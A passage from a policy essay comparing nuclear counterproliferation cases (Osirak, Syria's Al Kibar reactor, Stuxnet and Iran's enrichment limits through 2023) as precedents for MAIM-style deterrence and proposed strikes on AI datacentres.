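Iraq also hid the work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the real programme went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and a plan for 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995.

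The raid had also left the French weapon-grade fuel intact. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to combine it with other reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Together the two stocks held about 22 kg of uranium-235, close to a significant quantity. Iraq was still well short of a weapon when war began in 1991. Coalition aircraft then destroyed the known nuclear sites. Betts recounts that inspectors who arrived after the war found a huge infrastructure that Western intelligence had missed entirely.

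Imad Khadduri, another of the Iraqi scientists, makes a stronger claim than any of the academics. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, he says that he and his colleagues refused to work on weapons until the bombing made them angry enough to agree. Reiter thinks Khadduri overstates this. People who worked on Saddam's bomb also have an obvious motive to say they joined only after an Israeli attack.

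### Did the raid buy time?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued more modestly that it set Iraq back enough to keep it from having a bomb in either the war with Iran or the Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept it from ever getting one. Tamsett explains that the raid could have caused such a delay because Iraq, without the reactor, had to switch to enriching uranium, which was expensive and technically harder. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was harder and took longer, which is why she calls the effects of the raid mixed.

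If Osirak had survived, the 1991 war and the inspectors who followed would presumably have ended a plutonium programme too. Pollack's claim therefore holds only if Iraq, without the strike, would have had a bomb by the start of 1991.

Nobody can know whether the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb, but the estimates allow a rough test. If it had started in early 1982 and Iraq had cheated undetected for nine years, it would have made 9 kg of plutonium at the CIA's estimated rate, just over one bomb's worth, or 72 kg at Israel's. Unless the Congressional Research Service was right, the reactor's poor design alone would have offered little protection. The answer depends far more on whether the French and the IAEA would have caught the cheating, and 1,200 rod movements per bomb would have been very hard to hide.

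Iraq would also have needed a weapon that could use the plutonium. Its scientists had not mastered the explosive lenses or the neutron initiator by 1991, and Reiter doubts that a much smaller staff would have done so sooner. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the extra staff presumably worked on enrichment, which Iraq might not have pursued so hard if it had kept its reactor. It still suggests that Iraq lacked more than a reactor.

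The programme's growth after the raid does not prove that the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer, because a larger programme can still finish later if it has to take a harder route. The raid was also not the only thing driving Iraq. The Iranian revolution had already increased Saddam's interest in a bomb, and the war with Iran lasted until 1988. Comparing staff numbers before and after 1981 cannot separate these causes. Jafar's return is stronger evidence of the raid's effect because it came within three months of the raid and Saddam gave the raid as his reason.

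On this evidence, the raid probably did little to delay an Iraqi bomb, though it may have delayed one by some years. The evidence is much clearer that the raid made Saddam more determined and his programme harder to detect.

Yadlin's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on a long technical delay. He concedes that destroying a reactor sets a determined state back by only a few years and may spur it on, but other events can intervene in that time, as they did in Iraq. However, a government that bombs to gain time has to hope for similar luck, since the decisive event in Iraq was Saddam's own blunder in invading Kuwait before he had a bomb. Betts thinks Saddam might have had one if he had waited another year.

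### Osirak as a precedent for bombing data centres

The idea of an Osirak-style strike entered the AI debate two years before MAIM. In March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article calling for an international agreement to shut down large AI training runs. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was assembling the chips for such a run, member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky believes that a sufficiently powerful AI built with present methods would kill everyone.

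Critics objected that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky granted that his proposal was extraordinary but cited Osirak as a precedent, adding that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. One reader, who thought Israel had been right to attack, answered that Osirak was no precedent for enforcing a treaty because the raid was unlawful and no treaty had sanctioned it. Another pointed out that Israel, India and Pakistan had all stayed out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons without being bombed for it.

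The critics are right on the legal point, and the facts are worse for Yudkowsky than they said. Iraq had joined the NPT, and the IAEA told the Security Council that its inspections there had found no diversion. Israel had not joined, so an alliance enforcing a treaty on a non-member would be doing nearly the reverse of what Israel did. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky emphasizes lawful force, which he wants to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Iraq could have avoided the raid only by giving up a reactor that the NPT allowed it to have.

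Osirak supports MAIM more as a forecast than as a policy that states should openly adopt. The forecast requires only that a frightened government will attack and put up with the condemnation. Openly adopting the policy would mean threatening force, and the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use.

Yudkowsky's remark about Kuwait repeats Pollack's claim, which has the weakest evidence of any part of the story. Osirak adds to the comparison a strike that succeeded completely against the reactor building but may still have sped up Iraq's nuclear programme.

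## Israel's strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor, 2007

Syria built its reactor at Al Kibar in secret, with North Korean help and no inspectors on site, whereas Osirak had been a public project with a French contract and international inspections. Israeli aircraft destroyed the Syrian reactor early on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria denied that there had been a reactor, Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, and the two countries did not go to war. Syria is not known to have started another reactor.

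### Finding the reactor

Construction of the reactor began around 2001, in a canyon near the Euphrates in Syria's eastern desert. American intelligence had noticed the contacts behind the project but did not detect the construction at first. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), unnamed officials traced dealings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians back to about 1997. By 2003 they thought the two countries were probably working on something nuclear, and in 2005 they had signs of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region. Analysts then searched satellite images of the area and found a large building they could not identify.

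The building was already complete on the outside, with no massive power supply, ventilation or cooling system visible to suggest a reactor. The only good older images showed much the same thing. Syria had put thin outer walls and a false roof around the reactor hall to hide its shape, which resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. An earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor.

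Israel had little information either. Amos Yadlin, the Osirak pilot who by then ran Israeli military intelligence, puts its knowledge in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). The breakthrough came in March 2007. Al Majalla, citing the writer David Makovsky, reports that agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. In less than an hour they took secret files from his computer, including photographs from inside the Al Kibar building.

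By that spring the Americans had dozens of photographs too, but would not say how they got them. Some dated from before Syria put up the outer walls. They showed a steel liner for a concrete reactor vessel and, at the top of the vessel, vertical tubes for control rods and refuelling, arranged much like those at Yongbyon. Analysts matched windows, doors and a ventilation duct to the satellite images to make sure both sets of pictures showed the same building.

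Al Kibar was much better suited to producing plutonium than Osirak. Its gas-cooled, graphite-core design could run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need an enrichment plant to fuel it. The IAEA later estimated that the reactor would have produced at least 25 megawatts of heat. Reactors of this kind make a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so 300 days of operation would have yielded between 6 and 7 kg, not far short of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. The site had no power lines to carry electricity away and, unlike Osirak, no French technicians who might have noticed what happened to the fuel.

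### Confident about the reactor, less so about the bomb

The officials had given President George W. Bush four conclusions, and they told reporters how much evidence had supported each one at the time of the strike.

| Conclusion | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for a decade | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium |
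| The reactor was for a nuclear weapons programme | Low |

They believed all four. The low rating meant that they had little direct evidence for the fourth and were inferring it. They could think of no other sensible use for the reactor, and doubted that Syria would have accepted the expense and political risk for anything less than a bomb. But a weapons programme also needs fuel for the reactor, a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, and people to design the weapon. American intelligence had found none of these. One official told the reporters that there was no reprocessing plant in the region of Al Kibar, and conceded that the reactor "makes no sense without that".

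Michael Hayden, the CIA director, had presented the same ratings to Bush in June 2007. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that Hayden stressed the low rating to discourage a strike, because he considered the intelligence weak. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who had all taken part in the administration's deliberations, call Woodward's account "revisionist and misleading" in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*.

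In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), Jeffrey Lewis, the critic of breakout estimates, is puzzled that anyone was reassured by the failure to find a fuel plant or a reprocessing plant. The agencies might not have known where to look, since they had needed years to identify the reactor.

### Bush declines and Israel acts

Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked Bush to bomb the reactor. *Book excerpt*, from the journalist Yaakov Katz's history of the operation, describes their meeting in Washington on 19 June 2007. Bush was troubled that Hayden could not find the team that would build the weapon. Olmert replied that the team might be hidden inside Syria's military research centre, and that Syria would not need a missile warhead anyway. He said Syria could send 35 aircraft towards Israel, two of them carrying nuclear bombs, and the Israeli air force might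 not stop them all.

Bush considered an air strike but feared that bombing a country without warning or a stated justification would cause "severe blowback", according to Ynet's report on his memoir. He thought a covert raid too risky. According to TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'*, he told Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Four years earlier he had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. Brookings Institution's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) attributes much of his caution to that intelligence failure, which had left the agencies unwilling to support another major military operation based mainly on their findings.

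Bush chose the course favoured by his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice. As Elliott Abrams recalls in an article summarised by Daily Alert, she wanted to inform the IAEA, demand immediate inspections and a halt to the work, and go to the UN Security Council if Syria refused. The threat of force would remain in the background. Olmert told Bush he found this strategy "very disturbing".

Rice's plan to expose the reactor would have warned Syria that time was short, and Syria might have loaded the fuel while diplomats argued. Bombing the reactor after that would have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates, according to the Hudson Institute's review of Katz's book. Yadlin says Israeli intelligence thought it had about two months. In early August, satellite images showed that Syria had finished the pump house and the pipeline that would bring cooling water from the river. The American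 officials said that no work visible from outside then remained, although Syria probably needed some weeks or months of testing.

Israel attacked about a month later. The same officials said it neither asked for nor received a "green light" from Washington. As at Osirak, Israel's deadline for striking was the reactor's start-up, which would probably have come years before Syria could have had a bomb.

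### Keeping quiet

Israel had announced the Begin doctrine after Osirak, but it drew no public red line for Syria. A specific warning would have revealed that Israel had found the site.

Olmert and Vice-President Dick Cheney disagreed about whether to publicise a strike. Katz reports that Olmert wanted both governments to stay silent if Israel carried out the attack, to avoid provoking Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, into retaliating. Cheney wanted an American strike that everyone would hear about, so that Iran and others would "think twice". Both arguments make sense, but no government could act on both, because the publicity that might have deterred Iran would also have put pressure on Assad to retaliate.

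Olmert's approach prevailed. The Jerusalem Post's *An attack on a Syrian reactor* recounts that Israel sent Assad a private message through Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdogan. In it, Israel urged Assad to keep the attack out of the news, promised to do the same, and warned him against building another reactor. Syria's state news agency reported only that Israeli aircraft had dropped some munitions and left without causing damage. Assad said the reactor did not exist, which made it hard for him to retaliate for its destruction.

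The United States also kept its findings from the public for seven months, although it briefed 22 members of Congress. Officials feared that confirmation would push Syria to retaliate and perhaps start a regional war. By April 2008 they thought that danger had receded, and they hoped disclosure would help in talks with North Korea and increase pressure on Iran. Assad still denied everything. In an interview reported by the Associated Press (2008), he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site without anti-aircraft guns. Guns would have drawn attention to a building that Syria had tried to make look ordinary. Mosaic's *Lessons for the U.S. from Israel's 2007 Bombing of the Syrian Nuclear* (2018) notes that Israel first publicly took responsibility in March 2018.

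Nobody can be sure that Israel's silence prevented a war. Assad might have held back anyway, since Syria was much weaker. But the silence did let him do nothing without admitting a humiliation. A state practising MAIM would find it hard to offer a rival the same way out, because announcing the threat in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would make it harder for both sides to pretend that nothing had happened.

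### What the inspectors found

Syria began clearing the site within days. Workers covered the wreckage with tarpaulins, removed equipment, blew up what was left of the building on 10 October and buried the debris. The demolition exposed the heavy concrete structures around the reactor, which matched the photographs. Syria later put up a new metal building on the spot.

IAEA inspectors first visited the site in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria said had come from Israel's missiles. Syria said the destroyed building had been a missile facility, and refused to provide more information because the site was military. Inspectors did not return while Syria withheld cooperation, so the agency had to rely largely on those samples, satellite images and information from member states.

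The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concludes that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Much of the evidence concerns the site's water system. The pumps could supply enough river water to cool a 25-megawatt reactor, far more than a missile building would need, and a second pipe carried water back to the river downstream. Syria said the pumps served a water treatment plant 5 km away, but it had connected them to that plant only after the bombing. The uranium particles also had the wrong shape and distribution to have come from munitions.

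The IAEA regretted that nobody had given it the information in time, and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. Its Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2011. The agency still could not draw conclusions about three other sites it suspected were connected to the reactor.

It made little progress until 2024, when inspectors took samples at all three. At one of them they found natural uranium particles, some consistent with an early stage of fuel production (Arms Control Association, 2025). Assad fell that December, and the new government gave the agency much wider access. In July 2026 it also disclosed a hidden store. Liechtenstein (2026) reports in *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* that inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material.

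The store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, roughly one full load for a reactor of Yongbyon's size. The IAEA has now confirmed the reactor and established that Syria made the fuel domestically (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). One of the three related sites was for "planned reprocessing activities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Inspectors also visited a place where Syria stored large quantities of graphite (Axios, *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*, 2026).

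Lewis's suspicion was therefore largely right. Syria had a fuel plant that American intelligence had missed, and it planned to reprocess. Some doubt remains about how far it had got by 2007, because Al Majalla notes that the IAEA has not established when Syria made the rods. The agency has also not found a working reprocessing plant or any separated plutonium. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but said that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged", as Murphy reports. The low rating in 2007 accurately described the evidence but understated how much of a programme Syria had.

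### Why Syria did not rebuild

The strike left much intact. Yadlin says that Israel concentrated on the main building because any uranium Syria held would lose its value without a reactor. That judgement held for 19 years, although Syria still had the uranium. Iraq, by contrast, responded to the strike on its Osirak reactor with a much larger secret programme.

Nobody has reported any sign that Syria started a second reactor in the more than three years between the strike and the start of its civil war in 2011. The first had taken about six years to build, so even a replacement begun at once would probably have been unfinished when the fighting started. The war does not explain the inactivity before 2011, but it may well have ended any hope of rebuilding, and the area around Al Kibar later became Islamic State territory.

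Syria's dependence on North Korea explains more of it. A former director at Syria's military research centre told the broadcaster Al Sharq, in an interview cited by Al Majalla, that North Korea had provided "the most important part of the expertise, design and technical assistance". Syria had contributed the site, security and infrastructure. Saddam could assign thousands of his own scientists to enrichment, whereas Assad would have needed to buy another reactor. North Korea had not obviously abandoned him, though. American officials said North Korean advisers probably helped to assess the damage, and that nuclear cooperation continued after the strike.

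Syria soon faced other pressures. The IAEA began asking questions in 2008, and foreign intelligence services now knew what to look for. In August 2008 Israeli commandos shot dead Mohammed Suleiman, the general whom Israel held responsible for the project. No known document records Assad's reasons for his decision, so judging how much each cause mattered is partly guesswork. The strike probably mattered most in the first few years, because it destroyed six years of work that Syria could not easily repeat alone. The war then kept Syria from trying later, after the shock had worn off. If Israel had not destroyed the reactor, it could have run for three years or more before the war began, long enough to make plutonium for two bombs if Syria had also built a reprocessing plant.

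Syria built the Al Kibar reactor in secret, and outsiders identified it only in the last stage, after six years of construction. Israel's strike prevented Syria from finishing the reactor, but Israel had made no public threat that could have deterred Syria from starting it.

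## Iran's enrichment limits before the war, 2009 to June 2025

Israel could not warn Syria about the reactor at Al Kibar without revealing that it had found the site, but Iran's main enrichment plants were publicly known by the end of 2009. IAEA inspectors visited them regularly and reported what they counted, so other governments could set public limits and check whether Iran kept to them. Those governments disagreed about the limit. Israel set it at a stockpile of uranium enriched to 20%, and the United States at a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment altogether, but Iran ignored the order. The 2015 agreement known as the JCPOA aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year. By May 2025 Iran still had no bomb, but it could probably have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for one in less than a week.

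### Stuxnet

Sabotage came before any of these lines. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment plant. CBS News reported that it activated only when it detected the exact array of equipment installed at Natanz. It then altered the frequency converters that control motor speed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* infers from the frequencies in the worm's code that one target was the IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge.

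Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The IAEA's cameras recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment. But the plant's output held steady or rose slightly over the year, according to *Iranian nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet*, an Associated Press story in The Jerusalem Post. The Iran Times quoted the Institute's assessment that Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and expanded more slowly, while its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing.

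Stuxnet is probably the closest nuclear precedent for the covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder. It seems to have delayed the expansion of Iran's enrichment program by much of a year but barely reduced the amount of uranium Iran enriched. By August 2013, Natanz had more than 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges.

### Netanyahu's red line

Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in February 2010, saying it needed fuel for research reactors. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. The cartoon had marks at 70% and 90%, which puzzled many viewers because Iran had no uranium enriched that far. Arms Control Wonk's *Bibi's Bomb* (2012) explains that the marks stood for the share of the enrichment work already done once uranium reaches 5% and 20%, respectively.

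Netanyahu drew the line just below the 90% mark. Iran was to stop before it had enough 20% uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment, a point he expected it to reach by the spring or summer of 2013. In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) argued that a limit on enrichment would be easier to enforce than one on weapon work. A detonator could be built in a workshop the size of a classroom, which might never be found. Enrichment takes thousands of centrifuges in large plants, the only nuclear sites "that we can definitely see and credibly target".

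Netanyahu did not give his red line in kilograms. Analysts' estimates ranged from 225 kg, in a briefing by the British-Israeli research centre BICOM, to about 260 kg, and most were between 240 and 250 kg. He did not contest a figure of 240 kg when an interviewer put it to him, according to The Algemeiner's *Netanyahu Provides More Insight into His Red Line for Iran*. These are weights of uranium hexafluoride gas, nearly a third of which is fluorine. At 20% enrichment, 250 kg of the gas contains about 34 kg of uranium-235. A bomb takes about 25 kg, and the other 9 kg allows for what the enrichment plant would leave in its waste.

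### Staying below it

Iran kept making about 15 kg of the 20% gas a month and converting part of it into a solid oxide for reactor fuel. Its stock of the gas rose from just over 90 kg in August 2012 to 167 kg the following February, and then more slowly to 196 kg in November 2013. By then Iran had made about 410 kg in all, according to *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, Kimball and Thielmann, 2013). Without the conversion, the stock would have passed 250 kg many months before November 2013.

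Makovsky and Tudin (2013) report in *The Thin Red Line* that one senior Israeli official concluded Iran had "internalized our red line". Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, thought Iran had found a way around the line, because it could turn the oxide back into gas within a week. Davenport and colleagues were less worried, writing that reconversion would take weeks, that inspectors would probably notice, and that Iran might lose as much as 60% of the material. Even with that loss, the 214 kg Iran had converted would have yielded about 86 kg of gas, raising the stock to about 280 kg.

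Amos Yadlin, who had retired from military intelligence, said in 2013 that Iran had crossed Israel's red line. Netanyahu insisted that it had not, according to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*. Gary Samore, a former proliferation adviser to President Obama, doubted that the question had an exact answer, because Iran had never enriched uranium from 20% to weapon grade and even the Iranians did not know how much they would need. He preferred to call the line a "red zone".

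The timing also makes it hard to credit the speech alone. Arms Control Wonk notes that the stock of gas had already shrunk slightly between May and August 2012, so Iran was converting uranium before Netanyahu drew his red line. The threat may have given Iran a reason to continue.

Meanwhile Iran added centrifuges. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2013) lists 15,416 IR-1s at Natanz, up by 1,861 in three months, and 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2m model. Another 2,710 IR-1s were at Fordow, a plant under a mountain. Many of these machines were idle, but Iran could start them. Netanyahu's line limited how much of the enrichment work Iran could finish in advance, but not how fast it could do the rest. In The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Heinonen calculates that about 18,000 IR-1s could turn 3.5% uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium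 for a bomb in four to six weeks, without using any 20% uranium.

Netanyahu came to agree, saying later in 2013 that the 20% level no longer mattered because Iran could jump from 3.5% to 90% "within weeks, weeks at most", Israel National News reported. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official, had faulted him in March for focusing on a quantity that Iran could adjust at will. He told Reuters, in a story The Forward ran as *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'*, that nobody would decide on war over a few kilograms of 20% enriched uranium.

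The line probably did influence Iran. Iran's stock hovered just below the threatened limit for most of a year, which looks deliberate, and Iran had good reason to deny Israel a pretext. But the line left Iran free to get closer to a bomb by other means. A developer could similarly stay within a line against recursion, defined as AI research without human researchers, by keeping a few people nominally in charge.

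### Washington's line at the weapon

Obama's line came later in the process than that of Netanyahu, who wanted to deny Iran even the capacity to make a nuclear weapon. In March 2012 Obama said that his policy was to prevent Iran from obtaining one. Wilson Center's *Dealing with the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* took this to mean that he would not start a preventive war merely to deny Iran the option of building a weapon. Two of his intelligence chiefs told the Senate that enrichment to 90% would be "a pretty good indicator" that Iran was developing a weapon, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

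Military capability explains much of the difference. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned of a "zone of immunity", the point at which Israel could no longer do serious damage to Iran's programme. The Algemeiner's *Keeping U.S. and Israeli Red Lines Pink on Iran* explains that American forces could wait longer because they had heavier weapons. Israel's deadline at Osirak had also been the point at which it would no longer be able to strike.

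Netanyahu's quantity was less arbitrary than his cartoon made it look. *Limiting Iranian Nuclear Activities* (Levi, 2011) had already suggested basing such a line on how much warning other countries would need to respond. With plans ready, the United States might need only two weeks' warning to bomb the known plants, but it would much prefer two or three months, to gather support and protect its allies. Israel would want at least a month or two if it could not count on American help. Economic pressure would need six months or more. Levi argued that once Iran could finish before anyone could stop it, others should treat it as nuclear-capable, and he thought 250 kg of 20% uranium would barely put it in that position.

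The American red line depended on early warning. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said in 2013 that Iran could not divert inspected material and make a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium before anyone noticed. An Israeli official told Reuters how Iran might nearly do this. It could collect 230 to 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%, make the last few kilograms between the inspectors' weekly visits, and move everything to a secret site.

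### How the JCPOA got to a year

In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) reached an interim deal that required Iran to stop enriching to 20% and to dilute or convert its remaining 20% gas. Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, observed that the stock Netanyahu had warned about would fall to zero, so by his own measure he should have welcomed the deal. Netanyahu called it a "historic mistake", and by then he wanted Iran to dismantle its enrichment plants entirely.

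Obama had given up on that goal. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* describes how American policy moved from never allowing Iranian enrichment to allowing it on a managed schedule, and it treats breakout time as a product of the negotiations. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), Washington told its negotiators to get a deal that would keep Iran's breakout time at a full year for at least ten years.

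The White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* summarizes the framework that negotiators agreed to in April 2015, and the final agreement kept its main limits. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all IR-1s, and use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. It would also reduce its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and enrich no higher than 3.67%.

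The breakout formula shows how these limits reinforced one another. The table assumes that each IR-1 does one separative work unit (SWU) a year, that about 9,000 were running before the deal, and that the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb then takes about 5,360 SWU. Iran had already done more than half of this work by building up its large stock at 3.5%. A stock of 300 kg saves only about 950 SWU.

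| Limits applied | Working centrifuges | Low-enriched stock | Work left | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | ample | 2,000 SWU | 3 months |
| Centrifuges only | 5,060 | ample | 2,000 SWU | 5 months |
| Stock only | 9,000 | 300 kg | 4,400 SWU | 6 months |
| Both | 5,060 | 300 kg | 4,400 SWU | 10–11 months |

The top row agrees with the official estimate of two to three months before the deal. The bottom row is a little under a year, but IR-1s often performed worse than the table assumes. Heinonen put their average at 0.75 to 1 SWU, and at the lower rate breakout would take 14 months. The stock limit depended on the cap on enrichment level, because 300 kg of gas at 20% would contain about 40 kg of uranium-235, more than enough for a bomb. Some proposals for limiting AI borrow this method of combining caps.

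### Why a year

The United States considered a year long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response, according to The Washington Institute. Heinonen divides that year into time for detection and time for action. If Iran cheated openly, inspectors might need two weeks to notice, and the IAEA's Board another week or two to act. If Iran hid the cheating, laboratory analysis of samples from the plant would take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations another month. That would leave nine months, which on Levi's figures is enough to try severe sanctions and still have time for an air strike. Under the old breakout time of two or three months, detection alone could have taken all the available time.

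Some critics thought a one-year breakout time was still too short. Heinonen, the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh argued in Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb* that American agencies could take months to validate evidence of a violation before anyone presented the president with a case for action. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* drew a similar conclusion from the previous eleven years of dealing with Iran. Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* recommended preparing economic and military plans in advance, so that Iran would expect a breakout to fail. Advance planning seems the right answer, because a long breakout time is of little use if governments spend it debating how to respond.

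The inspections were meant to detect violations quickly. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary who helped negotiate the deal, described the approach as "don't trust…and verify, verify, verify". Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants and could follow the material and equipment that a secret plant would need. They would monitor uranium mills for 25 years and the production of centrifuge rotors for 20. Iran's nuclear-related imports would need approval through a special channel. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access, including to suspected undeclared sites.

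### Expiry dates, better centrifuges and secret plants

The deal's centrifuge limits were to last 10 years, and its limits on the uranium stockpile and enrichment level 15. Obama admitted to NPR in April 2015 that by years 13 to 15 breakout time might have "shrunk almost down to zero". He argued that it was already only two or three months, so the deal would gain more than a decade. The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide written while Congress was debating the agreement, projected a breakout time of a few weeks to a few months by year 15. It considered a sudden dash for a bomb unlikely even then, because the known plants would still be vulnerable to attack. It judged a slow expansion under civilian cover more likely, and thought it would be hard to rally other countries against this after Iran had kept its promises for 15 years.

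The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* warned, in terms close to Levi's, that if Iran could ever make bomb material faster than inspectors could detect it, Iran would in effect have nuclear weapons capability, even if it was complying with an agreement.

Better centrifuges would bring that day closer. The JCPOA allowed limited research on advanced models. Heinonen thought these might prove ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, but he expected Iran to need at least three years to make them work on a semi-industrial scale. Supporters of the deal replied that without it Iran could do the same research with no limits and fewer inspectors.

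Heinonen worried most about secret plants. Inspectors and spies had been slow to find the Soviet, Iraqi and Libyan programmes and the reactor at Al Kibar. The Belfer Center's contributors thought outsiders would very probably detect a major secret facility in Iran, because the agreement let inspectors watch the supply chain. But they thought outsiders could easily miss weapons research by a few people with little equipment.

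The agreement's supporters had the better case on secret enrichment plants, but they conceded most of the objection about its expiring limits and relied on future governments to deal with the problem. The agreement did not last long enough for anyone to learn whether that would have worked.

### From 3.67% to 60%

President Trump withdrew from the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for another year, and in January 2019 American intelligence still put its breakout time at about a year. Iran then began breaking the limits one at a time. The estimates below show a clear trend, though they come from different analysts and are not strictly comparable.

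| Date | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|
| 2013, before the interim deal | 2–3 months |
| January 2019 | about 12 months |
| June 2020 | 3–6 months |
| April 2021 | about 3 months |
| May 2025 | probably less than a week |

In May 2019 Iran announced that it would exceed the stock limit, and in July that it would enrich beyond 3.67%, as *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) records. The paper is from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), which opposed the agreement. Iran told the IAEA about each step in advance and promised to reverse them all if it got sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association read this as bargaining, and pointed out that breakout time had fallen sharply without any sign that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

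In July 2020 an explosion wrecked about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) estimates that this delayed a large expansion by at least a year but did not change breakout time, which depended on machines already installed. Iran's atomic energy organisation promised a larger building with more modern equipment. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020), some Iranians concluded that such attacks happen only to countries without nuclear weapons.

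Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021, under a law its parliament had passed days after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. In February it stopped applying the JCPOA's extra inspections. On 11 April another explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran had been expanding its capacity so fast that breakout time would soon have fallen to a month, according to JINSA's *Iran's Newest Nuclear Steps Won't Make Up for Delays Caused by Explosion* (2021). The explosion apparently took 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges offline, the same number the JCPOA had allowed, lengthening breakout time by almost two months.

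Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, a decision President Hassan Rouhani presented as an answer to the sabotage. Iran's desire for leverage in the talks on reviving the JCPOA, which had just begun, may also have contributed, but the timing suggests that the explosion at least hastened the decision. The sabotage reduced Iran's enrichment capacity, but the move to 60% mattered far more because it reduced the work left to reach weapon grade. Even a plant of the size that the JCPOA had left Iran could take a bomb's worth of uranium from 60% to weapon grade within days.

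In January 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to nearly 84% at Fordow. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the centrifuges. The IAEA later said this explanation was consistent with its evidence, and it did not report that Iran had collected any uranium at that level. Deliberately or not, Iran had still shown that uranium enriched to 60% needed little further enrichment to reach weapon grade.

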